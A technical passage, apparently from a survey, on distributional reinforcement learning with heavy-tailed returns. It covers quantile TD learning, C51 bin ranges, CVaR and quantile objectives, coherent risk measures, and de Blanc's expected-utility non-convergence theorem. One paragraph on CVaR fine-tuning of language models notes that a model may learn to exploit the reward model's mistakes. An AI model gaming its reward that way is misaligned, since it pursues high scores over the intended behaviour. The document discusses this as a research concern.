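With four values, the levels are 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. The values can be as large as the data require, so the designer doesn't have to guess a range. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as a reason later work turned to quantiles, since C51 often needs a new range when the size of the rewards changes.

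### An update that ignores the size of the surprise

*Quantile temporal-difference learning* (QTD) is the learning rule behind QR-DQN. When the agent moves from state s to s′ with reward R, it forms m targets R + γθ_j(s′), one for each learned quantile of the next state. It then changes each estimate θ_i(s) to

θ_i(s) + η × (τ_i − share of the targets that lie below θ_i(s))

The estimate rises when too few targets are below it and falls when too many are. The term in brackets always lies between −1 and 1, so each update moves an estimate by at most the step size η, however extreme the reward.

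Suppose state C is the last in an episode, its four estimates are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and η is 0.1. A reward of 10,000 puts every target above every estimate, so the estimates rise by 0.0125, 0.0375, 0.0625 and 0.0875. A reward of 4 would move them by the same amounts. Ordinary TD learning raised its estimate for C by 1,000 after the reward of 10,000. Under QTD, the targets for the state before C shift by less than 0.1.

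This protection is a disadvantage when the environment has little randomness. TD learning takes large steps when its estimate is far off and small ones when it is close, whereas a QTD estimate that is off by 10,000 moves no faster than one off by 10.

### The test with infinite variance

Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, tested whether averaging the quantiles learned by quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) estimates the mean return better than TD learning does. They built nine small environments by combining three kinds of transition with three kinds of reward. The transitions formed a fixed cycle of 10 states, a sparse random network of 20 states with six possible successors per state, or a dense random network of 20 states. The rewards were fixed, normal or exponential. They used 128 quantiles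 for QTD and a discount factor of 0.9, ran each setting 1,000 times, and compared the methods using the best of 40 step sizes for each. QTD had the lower mean squared error in all eight environments with randomness, but TD learning was far better in the fixed cycle with fixed rewards, which had none.

They then drew rewards from a Student's t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which has a finite mean but infinite variance. QTD reduced the error substantially under all three kinds of transition.

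The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. TD learning has infinite expected squared error with such rewards, so its measured error depends on which extremes turned up in the 1,000 runs. The rewards were also symmetric around their mean, which favors QTD because errors in the highest and lowest quantiles tend to cancel. A one-sided tail would have been a harder test. The comparison leaves out robust versions of TD learning, such as Cayci and Eryilmaz's.

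Bounded updates explain only part of QTD's advantage. Rowland, Tang and colleagues also tested a variant that keeps the bounded updates but builds its target from the next state's average rather than its separate quantiles. The variant generally did worse than QTD, and in several random environments it also did worse than TD learning. Its updates often had several times the variance of QTD's, so learning the distribution of the full return seems to reduce noise beyond what bounding the updates does.

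### The bias that more data cannot remove

TD learning converges to the true mean return under standard conditions, but the average of m learned quantiles generally converges to a different value. The average approximates the area under the quantile curve with m rectangles, and the height of the last rectangle is the quantile at level 1 − 1/(2m), however far the tail extends beyond that point.

For a Pareto reward with index 1.5, minimum 1 and mean 3, the average of m exact quantiles is 2.28 for m = 8, 2.55 for m = 32 and 2.71 for m = 128. The error shrinks like m^(−1/3), so halving it requires eight times as many quantiles. An agent choosing between this reward and a guaranteed 2.5 wrongly chooses the guaranteed reward with 16 quantiles and correctly chooses the Pareto reward with 32.

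The bias can accumulate over many steps, because every update discards the same part of the tail again. If rewards lie in an interval of width W, Rowland, Tang and colleagues bound the bias by

W / (2m(1 − γ)²)

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and m = 128, this bound is 0.39, compared with returns of up to 10. They also give a bound for unbounded rewards, which depends on the reward's extreme quantiles and on the average amount by which rewards exceed them. If every step gives a Pareto reward with index 1.5, the second bound is about 18.5 at the same γ and m, compared with a mean return of 30. Both are worst-case figures, and they found that tens of quantiles usually suffice in practice. In their main tests, 16 quantiles did about as well as 128, but none of the rewards in those tests had a tail heavier than exponential.

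### Which guarantees need moments

| Result | What it requires of the rewards |
|---|---|
| The return distribution exists and is unique | a finite average of log⁺\|R\| |
| Repeated exact quantile updates converge | nothing |
| QTD converges when it learns from samples | a finite mean |
| TD learning converges, in the usual proofs | a finite variance |
| The average of the quantiles approaches the mean return as m grows | a finite mean |
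| QTD's error shrinks at a known rate | values between 0 and 1, with smooth densities |

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) prove the second and third results in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*. An agent that knows the environment can make exact updates by computing the quantiles of the targets directly. Each exact update multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ. Their general setting assumes that mean rewards are finite, but this part of the proof compares only quantiles and does not use the mean. Their theorem on learning from samples keeps the assumption. It does not need finite variance because the updates are bounded, so a single reward cannot move the estimates far.

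*An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a similar result for C51's bins using the *Cramér distance*, the square root of the integrated squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. Exact updates again converge to a single limit, but that limit depends on the range of the bins.

Work from 2026 adds convergence rates, though only for well-behaved rewards. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with m quantiles and suitable step sizes, the largest error in any quantile shrinks like √(m/T) after T updates of every state, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many quantiles therefore need four times as many updates for the same accuracy. The proof requires the distribution function to change noticeably near each quantile, because that change pushes a wrong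 estimate back. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the assumptions about densities as critical. Far out in a Pareto tail the density is tiny, so this correction is very weak.

Gerstenberg and colleagues' algorithms work for small environments with known transition probabilities and reward distributions. Unlike C51 and QR-DQN, which store a fixed number of values, these algorithms store more with each iteration, so the approximation can extend further into a heavy tail as the calculation proceeds.

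These results all concern a fixed policy. When the agent also improves its policy, *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* reports that the learned distributions can be unstable.

### The number of quantiles decides the choice

QR-DQN learns a distribution of returns for each action and takes the action whose quantiles have the highest average. C51 uses the probability-weighted average of its bins instead, as *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. Even if the return has no finite mean, these averages are finite, and the designer's settings determine their values.

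Consider a Pareto return with minimum 1 and tail index 0.5. Its quantile at level τ is 1/(1 − τ)², so with m quantiles the learned values are

(2m/1)², (2m/3)², (2m/5)², …

and their average is about 4.93m − 1. With 32 quantiles this is 157, and with 128 it is 631. An agent that can have a certain 300 instead takes the certain 300 in the first case and the Pareto return in the second. The switch comes at 61 quantiles.

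The highest quantile contributes most of the average. With 32 quantiles, the highest is 4,096 and adds 128 to the average, and with 128 quantiles, it is 65,536 and adds 512. The next table gives the average for three Pareto returns with minimum 1, assuming the agent has learned every quantile exactly.

| Number of quantiles | Index 1.5 | Index 0.8 | Index 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.28 | 6.7 | 38 |
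| 32 | 2.55 | 11.1 | 157 |
| 128 | 2.71 | 17.3 | 631 |
| 512 | 2.82 | 26.1 | 2,526 |
| True mean | 3 | infinite | infinite |

Only the values in the first column approach a limit. In the other two, a designer who adds quantiles to make the agent more accurate also raises its valuation of the gamble, even without new information about it.

Training length also matters, because bounded updates take many samples to reach a distant quantile. Suppose the agent starts all 128 estimates at zero and uses η = 0.1. If each estimate follows its average update, the highest reaches only about 2,500 after a million samples, far below its true value of 65,536. The average of all 128 is then about 86, so the agent takes the certain 300. It would switch after roughly 44 million samples. With 32 quantiles, the average after a million samples would be about 83, so early in training the number of samples matters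 much more than the number of quantiles.

The number of quantiles also affects the distributions that the agent learns for earlier states. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads to this choice, with γ = 0.9. After full training, the agent with 32 quantiles learns a return of exactly 270 for the earlier state, because its updates assume that it will take the certain 300. The agent with 128 quantiles learns a distribution with a median of about 3.6, because its updates assume that it will take the gamble. Even the median learned for one state can therefore depend on how the agent averages returns in the next state.

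Symmetric tails cause less trouble. The quantile midpoints of a Cauchy distribution average exactly to its centre for every m, because each high quantile has a matching low one. An agent that learns these midpoints will therefore settle on the correct ranking of two actions with Cauchy returns by their centres, which an agent that compares sample means never does.

### The range of the bins decides it too

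With fixed bins, the estimated average depends on the upper limit, just as it depends on the number of quantiles in QR-DQN. If the bins run from 0 to V, the agent counts every return above V as V. The Pareto return with index 0.5 then has an average of 2√V − 1, which is 199 for V = 10,000 and 631 for V = 100,000. The agent again takes the certain 300 in the first case and the gamble in the second. Adding bins within the same range doesn't change either choice.

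The usual advice is to choose a wide range. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) sets the limits to the smallest and largest possible reward, each divided by 1 − γ, and tests other lower limits on two simulated tasks. With the rule's lower limit of −200, the agent succeeds 94.6 per cent of the time on a maze task and 98.6 per cent on a puzzle. With a limit of −100 it never succeeds at either, and with −300 it succeeds 96.0 and 94.2 per cent of the time. Choosing a wide range is therefore sensible when returns are bounded, but Pareto rewards have no largest value to put into the rule, and every wider range gives the gamble a higher average.

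A wide range also makes the rest of the distribution less precise. If 51 bins run from 0 to 100,000, they are 2,000 apart. The agent then represents a guaranteed return of 300 as an 85 per cent chance of 0 and a 15 per cent chance of 2,000. The mean is still 300, but the median is 0, so an agent that used the median would treat the guaranteed return as worthless.

In *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Osa and Harada (2026) let the agent learn the limits of the range during training. Their objective penalises both a wide range and targets that fall outside it. They find that no single fixed range suits every policy the agent passes through. Their agents use the bins to represent one expected value rather than a distribution of returns, and their tests are continuous-control tasks, so heavy tails remain untested. With an infinite-mean return, the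 learned limit would presumably depend on how heavily the objective penalises width.

For two-sided tails, the average depends on the position of the range as well as its width. A standard Cauchy reward has an average of about 0.73 with bins from −100 to 1,000, and about −0.73 with bins from −1,000 to 100.

Mousseau and colleagues avoid fixing either the values or the probabilities by comparing characteristic functions, which exist for every distribution. Their agent can learn both together, or fit a mixture of Cauchy distributions. One of their tests used rewards from such a mixture, with 51 bins or quantiles and half a million data points. The squared Cramér distance from the true distribution was 0.022 for fixed bins between −25 and 25, 0.017 for QTD, and 0.010 for quantiles trained with the new method. They also report Wasserstein distances of about 0.4, but these can only describe a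 finite sample or range, because the true Wasserstein distance from any bounded distribution to a Cauchy mixture is infinite.

Fitting a return distribution more accurately does not give it a mean if it has none. To rank actions under a Cauchy mixture, Mousseau and colleagues use the weighted average of the components' centres, which they acknowledge is a substitute for the mean. This value is the limit of the averages over ranges from −B to B as B grows. Symmetric ranges are a natural convention for symmetric components, but lopsided ranges give other limits, and the method has no equivalent for a one-sided Pareto return.

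### What the learned distribution does settle

The quantiles are stable. For the Pareto return with index 0.5, the true median is 4, and the median of 10,000 samples typically misses it by about 0.08. The mean of the same 10,000 samples lies between roughly 12,000 and 155,000 half the time.

The two agents that disagreed about the certain 300 have nearly the same information about the gamble. Two of one agent's 32 quantiles exceed 300, which puts the chance of winning more than 300 at 6.3 per cent. Seven of the other agent's 128 exceed it, which gives 5.5 per cent. The true figure is 5.8 per cent. Either agent could use its quantiles to compute a median, the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, or the chance of falling below some minimum, and so apply a decision rule that does not depend on the far tail. The designer still has to choose the rule, because the distribution alone does not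 determine whether a 6 per cent chance of more than 300 is worth giving up a certain 300.

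## Choosing by quantiles or by the average of the worst outcomes

An agent that has learned a distribution of returns still needs a rule for ranking actions. Two common rules replace the mean. With a *quantile objective*, the designer fixes a level τ between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the action whose return has the highest τ-quantile. At τ = 0.5 it maximises the median. With *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the agent takes the action with the highest average over the worst fraction τ of returns. (A quantilizer, despite its name, is a different design, which ranks actions and not outcomes.)

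A formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev's, which Luo and Delage (2026) use in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, turns CVaR into a maximisation over a single number b:

CVaR_τ(G) = maximum over b of b − E[(b − G)⁺]/τ

Here (b − G)⁺ is the amount by which the return G falls short of b, or zero if it doesn't. Raising b slightly increases the first term but also increases the shortfall for every return below b. The two effects balance when P(G < b) = τ, so the best b is the τ-quantile. Subtracting the average shortfall of the worst returns from this b leaves their average.

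Suppose action A's return is 5 less than a Pareto draw with minimum 1 and index 0.8, and action B's return is always 1. For τ = 0.1, the best b for action A is −3.86. The average shortfall below b, taken over all returns, is 0.0073. Dividing this by τ gives 0.073, and subtracting that from b gives a CVaR of −3.93.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | A |
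| 90 per cent quantile | 12.8 | 1 | A |
| Median | −2.62 | 1 | B |
| 10 per cent quantile | −3.86 | 1 | B |
| Average of the worst 10 per cent | −3.93 | 1 | B |

A returns more than B only 24 per cent of the time, so a quantile agent prefers A at levels above 0.76. A CVaR agent prefers A only at levels above about 0.97. At τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, which is infinite.

The level τ that the designer sets determines the agent's choice, as the number of quantiles did for QR-DQN. But τ has a meaning outside the algorithm, and once the designer has fixed it, more data make the agent's choice more reliable.

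### Gains without a mean and losses without one

CVaR works for A because it averages only the worst returns, which leaves out the upper tail. It fails when the heavy tail is in the losses. Let action C pay 5 minus a Pareto draw of index 0.8, which is A with its sign reversed. Its median is 2.62 and its 10 per cent quantile is −12.8. The worst 10 per cent of cases are those where the draw exceeds 17.8. Draws above that level also follow a Pareto distribution with index 0.8, which has an infinite mean, so the CVaR of C is minus infinity. The same is true at every level τ, because a smaller τ only moves the start of the tail, and for any loss tail with an index of at most 1.

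A CVaR agent would therefore accept a guaranteed loss of a million to avoid C. It also could not rank C against a version with every loss doubled. Its sample estimates would be finite, but they would keep falling as data accumulated, just as the sample mean of A keeps rising.

Every distribution has quantiles, but a quantile does not measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. An agent that uses the median prefers C to B, while one that uses the 10 per cent quantile prefers B. The second agent's valuation of C would not change even if every return of C below −12.8 were multiplied by a thousand. Luo and Delage give this insensitivity to catastrophes as their reason for optimising CVaR rather than a single quantile.

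### Why no finite coherent measure covers every return

Financial theory has a list of conditions for measuring risk, and one of its theorems explains why each rule has a gap. In *Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces*, Delbaen (2000) studies rules that set the amount of capital someone must hold against an uncertain loss. A *coherent* rule meets four conditions:

- A position that can never lose money requires no capital.
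- Two losses together require no more capital than the sum of their separate requirements.
- Doubling a loss doubles the requirement.
- Adding a fixed amount to a loss adds the same amount to the requirement.

Delbaen proves that no coherent rule gives a finite requirement for every random loss if the probability model includes a continuous random variable. The proof starts by assuming that such a rule exists. The Hahn–Banach theorem then gives a linear rule f that never requires more capital than the original, never assigns a negative value to a pure loss, and values a guaranteed loss of 1 at 1.

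The argument ends with a construction that Delbaen uses for a related theorem. For each n, all outcomes can be divided into 2^n equally likely events. The values that f gives to a loss of 1 on each event add up to 1, so some event A_n has a positive value v_n. Define a combined loss as the sum of n/v_n over every n for which A_n happens. The probabilities of the A_n have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many of them happen and the combined loss is finite. But f must give this loss a value of at least n for every n, so that value cannot be finite.

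The quantile rule is finite for every loss and meets the other three conditions, so it must break the second. CVaR meets all four where it is finite, so it must be infinite for some losses, such as C. Delbaen proposes accepting infinite capital requirements, which mean that no amount of capital makes the position acceptable, while still forbidding the opposite extreme, a position so safe that its owner could withdraw any amount.

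The extended theory also explains why CVaR can handle A. A coherent rule of the kind Delbaen extends takes the worst average over a set of alternative probability weightings. It avoids the forbidden extreme if, for every sufficiently unlikely event, some weighting in the set gives that event no weight. CVaR at any level τ below 1 meets this condition, because some weighting in its set gives no weight to an event of probability up to 1 − τ, even if that event brings an enormous gain. The ordinary mean does not meet it, because it has only one weighting.

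Delbaen (2009), in *Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables*, reaches a similar limit from weaker assumptions about which variables the measure covers. If a risk measure covers a Cauchy variable, every variable with the same distribution and every variable smaller in absolute value, it must be infinite for some of them.

### When pooling makes losses worse

The second condition expresses the usual case for diversification, that spreading risks does not increase them. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that spreading does increase risk for independent Pareto losses with an index of at most 1. An equal share of a pool of such losses is their average, which is more likely than a single loss to exceed any level above the minimum.

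The case of two independent Pareto losses with index 1 and minimum 1 shows why. A single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x. Half the total exceeds x whenever either loss is above d = 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. Half the total therefore exceeds x with probability at least (2d − 1)/d², which is more than 1/x for every x above 1. At x = 10, the exact probabilities are 10 per cent for a single loss and 11.5 per cent for half the total. The result carries over to Pareto losses with a smaller index, because each is a convex function of a loss with index 1, and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

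Pooling makes each person pay more often but pay less each time. Sharing 100 losses makes each person about 2.5 times as likely to exceed a very high level of loss if the tail index is 0.8, and one-tenth as likely if it is 1.5. Chen, Embrechts and Wang also show that the full result cannot hold when the mean is finite. A share would then have the same mean as a single loss, which is impossible if the share is more likely to exceed every level.

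*Some remarks on the effect of risk sharing and diversification* extends the result to any distribution more skewed than a Cauchy, and explains it using risks that have some chance of an infinite loss. If each of 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of an infinite loss and they share all their losses, each then has a 63 per cent chance of an infinite loss. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes further versions for losses that do not all have the same distribution.

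For gains, the same inequality favours diversification. In their work on Pareto profits, Chen and colleagues note that this benefit does not depend on how risk-averse the investor is. They also extend the comparison to capped Pareto variables, though it cannot hold at every level when the mean is finite.

On a single play, a median agent prefers B to A. Over 100 plays, however, the median total is about 970 from A and 100 from B, so an agent that maximises the median of its whole return takes A every time. Over 1,000 plays, even the average of the worst tenth of totals is higher for A. C has a higher single-play median than B, but its median total over 100 plays is about −970. An agent that applied the median to each reward separately would keep choosing C and would typically end up far behind. The designer therefore has to apply the rule to the return over the agent's whole horizon.

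### What it costs to find the best quantile

In a *quantile bandit*, the agent looks for the action whose reward has the highest quantile at a given level. *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (Lau and Scarlett, 2025) reviews earlier work in which the agent tries each inferior action roughly (1/Δ²) × log(1/δ) times, where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer. The gap Δ is a difference in probability, not reward. It is how far the agent can raise the quantile level for the inferior action, and lower it for the best one, before their ranking becomes uncertain.

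Extreme rewards don't enter this formula. For the median, the gap between A and B is 0.26, since A's return is at most 1 for 76 per cent of draws. After 25 tries of A, its sample median is above 1 about 0.2 per cent of the time, so an agent will almost always correctly choose B. Replacing the top tenth of A's payoffs with payoffs a million times larger would not change that 0.2 per cent.

Lau and Scarlett show that an agent can choose by quantiles when it learns only whether each reward was at most a threshold it chose. It locates the quantile by a noisy binary search over thresholds. Rewards can be unbounded, but the designer must know a range that contains the quantiles. The number of tries grows only with the logarithm of that range's width divided by the accepted error. For comparable agents that estimate means from one-bit answers, existing upper bounds grow in proportion to the range.

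### Estimating CVaR when losses are heavy-tailed

CVaR is harder to estimate than a quantile because it depends on how bad the worst outcomes are as well as how often they occur. If the agent averages the worst 5 per cent of returns, it uses only one sample in twenty, and those samples come from the heavy tail.

*Distribution oblivious, risk-aware algorithms for multi-armed bandits with unbounded rewards* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2019) describes an agent that has a fixed number of tries to find the action with the lowest weighted sum of mean loss and CVaR. The losses must have a finite moment of some order p above 1, but the agent needs neither p nor a bound on that moment, so its designer doesn't have to know how heavy the tail is.

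To estimate CVaR, the agent clips every loss to the interval [−b, b] and averages the worst fraction τ of the clipped values. (The truncated mean sets extreme values to zero, which would turn the worst losses into harmless ones.) If B bounds the average of |X|^p, the estimate misses the true CVaR by Δ or more with probability at most

6 × exp(−nτΔ²/(48b²))

provided b is larger than (2B/(Δτ))^(1/(p−1)), the quantile itself and Δ/2. The first requirement shows the cost of heavy tails. Halving τ doubles that minimum limit at p = 2 and multiplies it by 16 at p = 1.25. As p approaches 1, the minimum grows without bound.

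Because the agent doesn't know the right limit, it raises b slowly as it collects samples, as n raised to a power below 1/2. Its chance of choosing the wrong action after T tries falls like exp(−c × T^(1−q)), where the designer picks q between 0 and 1. An agent that knows p, B and the gap can achieve exp(−c × T). A smaller q makes the chance of a wrong choice fall faster, but the guarantee starts later because the limit takes longer to become large enough.

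Kagrecha and colleagues compared the agent with one that knew the moment bound. Both agents chose among ten actions, half with Pareto losses of index 3 and half with exponential losses, to minimise CVaR over the worst 5 per cent. Over 50,000 runs for each number of tries, their error rates were almost indistinguishable. The theoretical guarantees are far more conservative. With the second moment at most 2, as in that test, the inequality guarantees an error below 0.25 with 99 per cent confidence only after about ten billion samples. Kagrecha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the agents' error rates seem loose.

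Losses with index 3 have finite variance, so this was a mild test. In a harder test, the agents compared only mean losses, and one action had Pareto losses with index 1.9. An agent whose clipping limit grew slowly underestimated that action's losses and made more mistakes. With a loss index of 1 or less, no growth rate would help, because the estimate keeps rising with the limit, as the truncated mean does.

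### Why a CVaR agent can change its mind

An agent that maximises expected return can plan one step at a time, but one that maximises CVaR can't always do so, because its best plan from a later state may depend on how it got there.

Suppose an episode ends immediately with a return of 100 nine times in ten, and otherwise the agent must choose between A and B. Before the episode, the agent wants the plan with the highest average over the worst 10 per cent of returns. If it plans to take B, that average is 1. If it plans to take A, the worst tenth consists of A's payoffs, with any above 100 replaced by 100, and the average is 3.7, so A is the better plan. But if the agent reaches the choice and applies the same rule again from there, the average is −3.93 for A and 1 for B, so it takes B.

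To stick to its plan, the agent can fix b from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula at the start, keep track of the rewards it has received, and minimise its expected shortfall below b. With b = 100, the expected shortfall when it reaches the choice is 96.3 for A and 99 for B, so the agent still prefers A. Luo and Delage note that learning is slow with this method because the agent gets feedback only at the end of the episode. The agent also has to search for the right b.

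Quantile objectives also depend on the past, but Luo and Delage describe a way to plan for them step by step. The agent learns the best achievable quantile for every state and every level. Its first target is z, the value it expects at its chosen level. After a reward r, the new target is (z − r)/γ, and the agent looks up the lowest level at which the next state can reach that target. It then takes the best action for that level. The agent becomes more cautious after a good early reward, because the target falls, and takes more risk after a bad one.

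### Blindness to successful episodes

Many deep learning agents avoid this bookkeeping by using only policies that depend on the current state alone. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) uses such policies and does not need to know the transition probabilities, but it acknowledges that the best CVaR policy may not be among them. In the version that Luo and Delage describe, the agent runs N episodes, estimates the τ-quantile q of their returns, and keeps only the worst τN episodes. It weights each one by R_i − q, where R_i is the episode's return, so the update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely.

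At τ = 0.1, the agent discards nine episodes in ten, including all the best ones. It may also stop learning if the worst episodes have equal returns. In a maze, for example, an agent might get −100 whenever it runs out of time, which happens in 95 per cent of its early episodes. In a batch of 20, the two worst episodes almost certainly both return −100. Then q is also −100, every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. The agent could learn from a batch only if at least 19 of the 20 episodes succeeded.

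*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem *blindness to success*. It proves that if the worst fraction β of returns are tied and β exceeds τ, the chance of escaping falls exponentially as β − τ grows. To waste less data, it proposes sampling difficult conditions more often, which requires some control over the environment's randomness.

*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) mixes a return-maximising policy with an adjustable one so that the agent can learn basic skills from all its data. Luo and Delage point out that this works mainly when cautious and return-maximising agents should act alike in most states.

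*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but reduces returns above a threshold b to b. For a fixed b, minimising the expected shortfall (b − G)⁺ is the same as maximising the mean of min(G, b), so the cap preserves the CVaR objective if b is the τ-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy. That quantile is unknown in advance.

Luo and Delage instead combine the standard update with one based on quantiles. CVaR is the average of the quantiles below level τ, so both updates serve the same goal, but the quantile update uses every episode. They tested the method on three tasks with ten random seeds each. In the maze task, the shortest path crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30, and a cautious agent should take a longer path. The standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy. Return capping reached high returns but did not always learn the safe path, even though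 the researchers gave it the correct threshold. The combined method learned the safe path quickly and reliably. It also had the highest CVaR in a lunar landing task and performed well at balancing a pendulum.

It is unknown whether the quantile update converges from an arbitrary starting policy. The noise added in all three tasks was normally distributed, so the update has not been tested on heavy-tailed losses. Such losses would probably cause problems, because the weights R_i − q have no lower limit. If the tail index of the losses is below 2, the weights have infinite variance, and a single episode with a very large loss can dominate an update.

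### CVaR in language-model training

For a language model, the return is usually the score that a reward model gives to a response, minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The 2024 method RA-RLHF maximises the average return over the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes the level τ as an input, so a user can adjust its risk aversion without retraining. A second network learns the threshold b for each prompt and level.

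The next table shows results for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The safety scores are the negative of a harmfulness score, and the film-review scores are a classifier's probability of positive sentiment. Higher is better for both. The adjustable model was not trained at the two levels in the table.

| Average score over | Untrained | RA-RLHF, worst 10% | RA-RLHF, worst 90% | Adjustable model |
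|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: worst 20% of responses | −2.83 | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Safety: worst 80% | −2.38 | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Film reviews: worst 20% | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews: worst 80% | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10 per cent gave better results at both levels. On film reviews there was a trade-off, but the standard deviations across five seeds were about 0.2 to 0.3, as large as many of the differences. Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model judge the responses. Versions trained for each level won between 49 and 56 per cent of comparisons with the adjustable model, so the adjustable model did nearly as well.

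*RiskPO* (2025) applies a risk-based objective to tasks with checkable answers. Rewards in these tasks are usually bounded, as are the film-review scores, so the results are evidence about ordinary bad responses, not about tails that dominate an average.

Liu and colleagues leave open how to choose τ. They report that no accepted procedure exists in any field that uses CVaR, and that studies of energy systems often just try several values between 0.1 and 0.01.

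They also warn that a model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. CVaR gives only partial protection against this. One response with a mistakenly high score has little effect on CVaR, because it is not among the worst. But if the model learns to produce such responses every time, its worst responses also get high scores, so its CVaR rises.

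## Changing the utility function or the decision rule

Quantile and CVaR agents deal with a missing mean by ignoring part of the distribution. An agent can also count every outcome and average the outcomes' *utility*, a number for how much the agent values each one. If utility rises more slowly than the return, a huge return adds less to the average. Other proposals drop averages and compare whole distributions.

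### Hypotheses whose payoffs outgrow their probabilities

An agent's own uncertainty can give its return estimates a heavy tail, even if it has never received an extreme reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Peter de Blanc proved that such an agent cannot rank its options by expected utility if its utility function is computable and unbounded.

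De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent whose environment is an unknown function from actions to outcomes, both represented by whole numbers. The agent has tried some actions and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. These probabilities may shrink quickly, but a computer must be able to calculate a positive lower limit for each. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every untried action is then a sum that does not converge.

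The proof numbers all programs and fixes an untried action k. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered up to x gives for k, ignoring programs that never halt. No computable function is above B for all sufficiently large x. If one were, adding a large enough constant to it would give a computable function F that is above B everywhere. But a program can refer to its own number, so some program p outputs F(p) for k. Then B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being above B everywhere.

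De Blanc turns each program n that halts on k into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis matches everything the agent has seen and, for any other action, predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the output of program n. Its probability is at least 1/q(n) for some computable function q. Since B exceeds q infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses contribute a term (probability times utility) of absolute value at least 1, so the expected utility sum cannot converge.

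A rough example shows why promised payoffs grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Suppose each extra character in the description of a hypothesis divides its probability by 256. Changing a promised payoff from 10^10 to 10^100 adds one character and multiplies the payoff by 10^90.

More data does not help, because some hypotheses always fit all the data so far and predict an enormous payoff next. Taking the square root or logarithm of the utility does not help either, because the result is still computable and unbounded. However, the agent's distribution over utilities still has a median.

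In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) extends the theorem to an agent that acts and observes forever and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of observations. If a program can find, for any utility level, a finite sequence of observations that guarantees a utility above that level, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a program can also find observations that guarantee a utility below any given level, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

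### Ways out of the theorem

De Blanc names four ways out:

- The utility could depend on the state of the world and not on the agent's observations. The theorem then no longer applies, though a similar argument might.
- The utility could be uncomputable. De Blanc's example is the length of the shortest program that produces the observations, which is unbounded but has a finite expectation. An agent could not calculate it, however.
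- The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, at the risk of excluding the true one.
- The utility could be bounded, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest solution.

An agent with bounded rewards and a constant discount factor already has a bounded return, so the theorem does not affect it.

Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, so the probabilities they assign to what comes next add up to less than 1. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance. The agent then considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures and uses the one with the lowest expected utility.

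Whether stopping is interpreted as death or ignorance can reverse the agent's choice. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the environment stops first. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3 if stopping means death. If stopping means ignorance and every reward must be 1 or 2, the agent assumes a reward of 1 at each missing step, so always taking the risky action is worth 4/3.

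De Blanc's theorem still applies under this pessimism, which affects only the missing probability and leaves the weight of hypotheses that predict enormous payoffs unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter show that the worst-case average is finite for a bounded utility but may be infinite for an unbounded one.

They also require the utility to be *continuous*, so events far enough in the future barely change it. With finitely many possible actions and observations, a continuous utility is automatically bounded. A bounded utility need not be continuous, however, and if it isn't, the agent may have no best policy. Suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

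### What a bound on utility costs

A standard utility function with an upper bound is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx)

where x is the return and α is a positive number that sets how quickly utility approaches its limit of 1. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the agent considers equally good. For CARA it is

−(1/α) × log(average of e^(−αX))

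Behnamnia and colleagues' log-sum-exponential estimator computes the same quantity from samples, with λ = −α. Unlike λ, α stays fixed as data accumulate, because it represents a preference.

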